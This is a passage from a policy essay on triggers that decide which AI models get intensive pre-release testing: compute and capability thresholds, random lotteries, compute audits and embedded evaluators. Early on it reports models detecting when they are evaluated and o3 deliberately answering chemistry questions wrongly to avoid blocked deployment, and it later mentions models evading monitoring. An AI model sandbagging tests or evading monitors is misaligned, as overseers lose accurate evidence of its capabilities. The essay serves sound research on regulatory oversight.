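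A trigger's wording can also leave room for interpretation. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without its usual safety report, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without the safeguards its own framework required for a model so capable at hacking. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only if a model could also act autonomously for long periods. Neither case proves gaming, but both show that a company can decide whether its trigger applies by interpreting its own text, leaving outsiders with little information to check that decision.

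Screening tests can also stop distinguishing between models. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that developers justify releases partly by showing an upper limit on what a model could do, and that they are running out of suitable tests for this. If every new model scores high enough on the automated screen for dangerous knowledge to trigger a deep study, the screen no longer saves expert time, which was its purpose.

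The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also test models before release, but developers can decline. According to Rijo, OpenAI reported 5,000 hours of red-teaming for GPT-5 with these and other partners.

Unlike a factory or a tax return, an AI model can itself distort the result of its test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones far better than chance. In experiments that OpenAI and Apollo Research reported the same year, o3 deliberately answered chemistry questions wrongly after reading that a high score would prevent its deployment. Davidmanheim quotes Pachocki as expecting models to become still more aware of evaluation and training as loss falls.

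### Documented gaming and possible gaming

There is no documented case of a developer trying to avoid testing by holding a model's compute below a legal threshold, making its loss look worse, or weakening a screening test. This is hardly surprising for loss, since no loss threshold exists yet. Compute thresholds do exist, and developers routinely use methods that would get a model under them, so gaming is possible and may already have happened. The best-documented behaviour is models underperforming in experiments, where researchers had given them a reason to.

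The absence of cases is weak evidence that developers behave well. Economists found bunching in Spain by counting hundreds of thousands of financial statements. A few dozen models from a dozen developers don't provide a smooth curve to compare against, and two or three models could easily fall just below California's 10²⁶ threshold by chance. Outsiders also don't know the true compute figures. Until December 2026 their estimates for Claude were generally too high, so anyone looking for a cluster below the threshold would have wrongly placed some of Anthropic's models above it.

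Developers have one motive not to understate their models' capabilities, because high scores sell models. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on a popular leaderboard that was tuned for conversation and differed from the one it released to the public, which was gaming of a sort, but aimed at looking more capable. A developer has no such reason to want a high score on a test of how much a model can help with biological weapons. It could advertise record results in programming while hoping for a low score in virology, so the sales motive offers little protection against understated results on the tests that matter most here.

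## Designing AI testing triggers in the light of the inspection record

OSHA oversees millions of workplaces, whereas an agency that tests AI models might have 40 to choose from in a year. Many of the methods in earlier sections need large samples. Forty models are too few to train a reliable risk score or measure bunching, and the agency would learn much less from a lottery than a tax authority does.

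Having so few developers to watch also has advantages. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that very few companies can train a model at the frontier, and they do so no more than about twice a year. A regulator can therefore keep staff at each one, which no customs service could do with its importers. But a company that meets the same testers every few months will probably learn their methods about as fast as the Chilean fish sellers learned the inspectors' habits.

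A tax agency that misses a cheat loses some tax, but missing one dangerous AI model might also help somebody cause a disaster. Suppose an intensive test costs $2 million and could lead a developer to fix a flaw that would otherwise do $10 billion of harm. The test is worth its cost if the chance of that is above 1 in 5,000. An agency could therefore spend its money well on tests that nearly always find nothing, so the hit rate is an even worse guide here than in tax.

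### What should set off a test

In OSHA's data, predicted harm was a reasonable proxy for the harm an inspection would prevent. The closest equivalent for an AI model is a measure of its dangerous capabilities, but the intensive test is meant to produce that measure. The choice of which models to test intensively therefore has to be based on something easier to obtain.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that thresholds for compute, capability and risk serve different purposes and can't replace each other. Compute suits a first screen because a developer can estimate it before training starts. *Beyond Training* (2026) also supports compute as a first screen, but notes that every existing regime attaches duties to training compute and none to inference, the computing a model uses when it answers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says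 that setting a threshold below the level of the leading models is the most cautious option, but may burden developers for no benefit.

The size of the developer is a poor guide to which model to test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by experts the state's governor convened, warned that thresholds based on general features of a company can miss important developers. It favored compute over other measures of cost but advised regulators to combine it with other information. It described triggers based on risk evaluation results as promising but hard to apply in practice.

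*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues instead for regulating companies, because "the model" is an unstable thing to regulate. Thresholds written before reasoning models existed failed to cover them, and future models may keep learning after release, which would leave no finished version to classify.

In the Texas study of polluting plants, most of the simulated gain came from owners taking more care because a violation at one plant would bring inspectors to all their plants. This effect should carry over well to AI, since the main developers each have several models, whereas most Texas plants are their owner's only one. So a regulator could decide by company who must keep records and admit auditors, and by model which systems get the expensive tests.

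*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) proposes another trigger, the agent's degree of autonomy. Autonomy is closer to how harm happens than a count of training operations is. However, customers partly decide how long an agent runs unsupervised, so a developer may not know before release how autonomously it will operate.

The most direct trigger would be an estimate of the risk itself. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) consider four ways to slow AI development, and their ideal is a cap on risk that independent assessors enforce. They concede that such judgements are subjective, which makes the system vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Estimating a model's risk also requires assessing the model, so the estimate works better as the result of an intensive test than as the trigger for one.

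### Making any one of several measures enough

A developer that can avoid testing by changing one number will focus on that number. Spain's audit rule, which covers firms that meet two of three conditions, showed that adding measures doesn't help much if a firm can avoid the audit by staying below the threshold on one of them. A safer rule is to test a model if any one measure is high.

This rule produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator has three measures with unrelated errors, each of which misses 20% of dangerous models and flags 10% of harmless ones.

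| When a model goes to intensive testing | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Any one measure is high | 0.8% | 27% |
| At least two are high | 10% | 2.8% |
| All three are high | 49% | 0.1% |

Testing 27% of harmless cases would be unworkable in tax, where it would mean tens of millions of audits, but among 40 models it means about 11 tests. The any-one rule therefore suits AI better than most of the fields it comes from. The true miss rate would be higher than 0.8%, though, because the errors are correlated. For example, a model that uses little compute and gains most of its ability late in training could fall below both a compute threshold and a loss threshold.

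The EU already has a rule of this kind, since exceeding its compute threshold is only one of several ways a model can be found to pose systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a protein-design model, because of its other properties, even though training it took about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. California's heaviest duties, by contrast, apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue, so a developer that falls short on either avoids them.

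*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests auditing any system that crosses either a general capability threshold or a threshold for a particular kind of risk. A general threshold alone could miss a model trained mostly on biology, which might do badly on a general benchmark and still be dangerous if misused.

The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Kaplan, replying to OpenAI's proposed loss limit, would track three things alongside loss: a model's overall capability once training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Faisal adds that Kaplan wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify these figures for models that outsiders can't use. Kaplan meant the measures for pacing development, but a regulator could also use them to choose which models to test.

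Possible triggers for testing differ in how easily a developer could distort them. Overall capability is probably the hardest to distort, because high scores attract customers. It resembles Italy's threshold for small firms, which a firm could clear only by declaring more revenue. A developer might still try to score badly only on the regulator's tests, but the regulator could compare those results with what the released product does. The ability to evade monitoring is more closely related to danger but much harder to measure, since a model good at evasion may also be good at hiding that ability.

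### Two random tests among 40 models

Triggers miss some dangerous models, so a regulator might test a few of the others at random. Suppose that 40 models appear in a year, triggers send 6 to intensive testing, and the regulator draws 2 of the other 34 by lottery. A given model below the line has a 2 in 34 chance of selection, or 5.9%. For a developer with four such models, the chance that the regulator draws at least one is

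1 − (30/34 × 29/33) ≈ 22.5%.

At a testing rate of 5.9%, a penalty must be 17 times what a developer saves by evasion to deter one that cares only about money. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which would deter only evasion that saves less than about $59,000. That is surely far below the cost of an expert study and a delayed release. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximum fine is €150 million, which would outweigh savings of up to €8.8 million. If the tests catch only half of the evaders tested, both savings thresholds halve.

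The regulator could also test more models at random. If the penalty is five times the saving, the break-even chance of being tested is 20%, so the regulator would have to test 7 of the 34.

But a dangerous model below the line isn't proof of an offence, because the developer may simply have trained it efficiently. A fine makes sense if the developer gave false figures or hid results, but not if the danger honestly surprised it. In that case, Harrington's two groups offer a better response. After a developer's model failed a random test, the regulator could test every new model from that developer until several in a row passed. It could easily do this with a dozen developers, and they might fear the delays more than a fine. Harrington's idea applies reasonably well to AI, although the students in the laboratory responded to this kind of incentive much less than the theory predicted.

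Random tests are much worse at measuring how many dangerous models the triggers miss. If both tests come up clean, the usual formula for the highest share p that remains plausible is

(1 − p)² = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 78%.

Because there are only 34 models, the exact limit is slightly lower, at 25 models, or 74%. Either way, two clean tests provide almost no information about the rest. To be 95% confident that fewer than four of the 34 are dangerous, the regulator would have to test 18 and find nothing. To rule out even one with the same confidence, it would have to test 33. The IRS can estimate tax compliance from its research audits because it selects more than 13,000 returns. A year's AI models are too few for any regulator to do the same. A bad result would still be valuable, because even one dangerous model below the line would show that the triggers have a gap.

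Repeating the lottery helps a little. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in those 8. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit, but a 69% chance over three yearly audits. Similarly, a developer that has four models below the line every year faces a 53% chance over three years that the regulator draws at least one of them. But a fault in a company's controls can remain until the third audit, while an AI model may be obsolete or have already done the harm by then.

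Lotteries work much better for things that exist in large numbers inside a developer. For example, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes checking whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI does for them. If 25% of research contributions would fail such a check, 17 random audits over three months would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, compared with 44% for two audits. Under the proposal, auditors could select some contributions by warning signs, but would choose a portion at random so that they can follow trends.

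Auditors could also randomly sample training environments, the practice tasks a model works on during reinforcement learning. Anthropic has thousands of them, and 凤凰网 reports that, according to the company, flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If 1% of the environments were flawed, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one flawed environment. The method of tax research audits therefore carries over to AI, provided auditors sample a developer's work rather than its list of models.

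### Counting related models and later changes

Chemical-safety rules add up the contents of tanks that could burn together. AI rules need a similar way of adding up compute, but models don't combine as tanks do. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and makes three versions of it, each with another 10²⁴. The developer has used 11 × 10²⁴ in total, above the EU's threshold, but only 9 × 10²⁴ went into any one version, and the other two versions don't make it more capable. So to predict a model's capability, it makes more sense to count all the compute that went into that model than to add up the whole family's. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) recommend that regulators count later training and the reuse of earlier models towards the threshold.

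The family is still a useful unit for testing. A regulator could test its most capable member thoroughly and run cheaper checks on the others, which would also reduce the burden on developers that release many versions.

Deciding when another company's changes should trigger new tests is harder. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) compares several possible triggers, and each has a weakness. Control of the model's weights (its internal numbers) is easy to establish, but using it as a trigger could unfairly penalise open models and would miss changes made through a developer's online service. The amount of data used for the changes is also easy to measure and is a better indicator of their extent. But changes made with little data can sometimes increase the risk, so a threshold on quantity would miss some risky changes.

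Developers also change their own systems after testing. Brundage and colleagues note that a developer may alter how a product coordinates several copies of a model, or train the model further, without letting outside testers look again. They want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. They mention stampr-AI, a tool that checks for changes in a model's "fingerprint" through its public interface. The fingerprint comes from the model's behaviour, so renaming a model wouldn't hide it the way a new name can hide an old trucking firm. The tool doesn't show whether a change is dangerous, and it doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally.

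### Who checks the developer's figures

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to verify that reported training compute is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its relevant training runs. The unrecorded injuries at American workplaces and the customs declarations that bypassed Madagascar's lottery give good reason to worry about both inaccurate reports and undisclosed runs.

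*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, treats secret training as less of a concern. Only a few data centres are large enough for it, so a regulator could find and audit them, routinely or at random. This argument is convincing for undeclared data centres but less so for declared ones, where the developer can describe a training run as something else.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, sets out the most detailed scheme for checking what AI companies declare about their computing. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who started it, how long it ran and what data it used. The company would then classify the jobs and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In the paper's example disclosure, 64% of the computing goes to research that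 makes AI more capable, 19% goes to serving customers and 7% is idle.

The scheme is meant to slow AI down by shifting computing away from research. But a full account of every chip would also help a regulator enforce a compute threshold, because it would have to cover all the computing. The auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours in the period and ask about any gap between that total and the computing reported. GasyNet eventually found the missing customs declarations with the same kind of comparison.

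Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand determined cheating, but they believe further measures could limit the error to about 6%. A company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, does about 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations in two weeks, and 6% of that is 2.9 × 10²⁴. At that rate, the unexplained computing would reach the EU's threshold for a single model in about seven weeks. Such accounts are therefore better for showing how a company divides its computing than for proving that no model has crossed a low threshold.

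Dean and Larsen also propose publishing descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that the company says don't advance capabilities, drawn at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the computing in that category were mislabelled, 30 draws would miss all of it only about 4% of the time. This assumes readers would recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which a company would have every reason to word carefully.

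Larsen and Dean want companies to face real liability for false reports. The disclosures could start as part of the safety frameworks that California requires and later move into financial filings. They acknowledge that a company could still mislead without an outright lie, by using outside computing or stretching a category. Larsen and Dean (2026) say on their blog, where they introduce the scheme, that nearly every plan for slowing AI would benefit from such disclosures, but that they aren't very confident in any particular detail.

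A regulator can't determine from compute accounts whether a developer tested a model properly. Several companies have turned to embedded evaluators to check this. These are outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes them one of five principles for legislation, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the speed of development. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has already begun to work with such evaluators.

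Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and report their findings publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if the developer ignores them. Apollo Research does evaluations itself, so it has a stake in the proposal, but its conditions are sensible. OSHA's audits of injury logs were weak partly because they relied so heavily on employers' own documents.

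Close contact also brings the opposite danger, that an evaluator who depends on a developer for payment or access to the next model may go easy on that developer. Brundage and colleagues want evaluators to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking jobs at companies they have assessed. They also suggest studying other ways to pay for audits, such as through insurers or a regulator-run fund. To prevent arrangements like those between brokers and inspectors in Madagascar, a regulator should assign evaluators to developers and rotate them. But there may not be enough evaluators to rotate. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff between them.

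### How often to move the line

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper, while better algorithms let some dangerous models fall below it. Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶. They extrapolated from data for 2017 to 2023, so the ranges don't reflect later changes in how developers train models.

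They also considered a moving threshold that covers any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. That would suit an agency with a fixed number of testers, but a steady workload doesn't mean a steady risk. Suppose the largest run grows from 5 × 10²⁶ operations to 2 × 10²⁷. The threshold then rises from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, and a new model trained with 10²⁶ operations no longer needs a test. If that model can help someone make a weapon, it is no less dangerous because a rival has trained something bigger. Brundage and colleagues' definition of frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best has a similar weakness. For dangers of this kind, the compute threshold should fall as training gets more efficient.

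Thresholds on other measures can go out of date even faster. Cotra and Denain fitted trends to OpenAI's pretraining loss and found that the decline sped up about sevenfold in early 2026. A threshold set 0.02 below the best model's loss would have lasted about 11 months on the old trend, but would last less than seven weeks on the new one.

The IRS's decades-old risk scores show how outdated a rule can become when nobody has to revise it. An AI law should probably let the regulator change the threshold without new legislation, as the EU's does, and require the regulator to reconsider it about every six months. The law could also require an immediate review if a random test finds a dangerous model.

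Frequent changes also have drawbacks. *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues' Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, warns that lawmakers may entrench bad policies if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Developers also need to know their duties before they commit months of work to a training run. A regulator could apply each change only to runs that start some weeks later, but this would encourage developers to start runs before the change applied.

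### What to keep from the developers

Legal certainty requires regulators to publish the thresholds that create duties, as they do for chlorine tanks, but not the questions in a test or the result of a lottery. The Chilean and Italian evidence suggests that regulators should publish the rule, the odds and the consequences, and draw lots for which models to test only when the models are finished. A developer then can't prepare one model for testing and neglect the others. The draw also has to come before release, because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

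Taylor (2026), who established the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that safety benchmarks should be public and interpretable. Public tests let outsiders repeat the results and find mistakes. However, a developer can train a model on a published test, which makes gaming easier than it is for a bank that has studied the Fed's equations. For this reason, Lifland and colleagues recommend including some private benchmarks in any measure of capability. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the methods, the scoring and old questions, but keep the current questions private. Questions about how to make weapons should stay private anyway.

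### Small developers and the case for testing everything

An intensive test that is a minor expense for a large laboratory could be a serious problem for a small one. Brundage and colleagues warn that startups unable to afford even a basic audit might give up on a product. They mention letting technically expert regulators grant quick exemptions, but expect some mistakes whatever the method. Demand for audits could also exceed supply and encourage auditors to produce cheap, poor ones.

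The regulator should pay for random tests. If a test costs $2 million, the expected cost for each of the 34 models in the example is only about $118,000, but a small company whose model was selected would have to pay the full $2 million. Public payment removes most of that unfairness without exempting small developers, whose models may be just as dangerous. It doesn't remove the delay, so the regulator should also have a deadline for finishing the test.

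A regulator could also test every frontier model. No tax agency could audit everybody, but an AI regulator might manage to test 40 models. If each test took ten experts six weeks, 40 tests would need about 52 people working full time, compared with about 10 for the 8 tests in the example. That is a large part of the existing workforce, but the cost is small compared with what developers spend on computing. Testing every model would also end much of the gaming, because developers would have no reason to stay below a threshold that didn't affect whether they were tested.

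The estimate of 52 people depends on the number of frontier models staying at 40. Kumar and Manning's forecasts suggest that it may not, and each model may need new tests after major changes. Biologists also can't do the work of hacking experts. Testing every frontier model would still require a definition of "frontier", so developers would have a reason to stay below that line instead. A more practical version would give every model from a large developer a moderately thorough test and use the triggers to decide which models get the most expensive studies. A developer that avoided a trigger would then still face the moderately thorough test.
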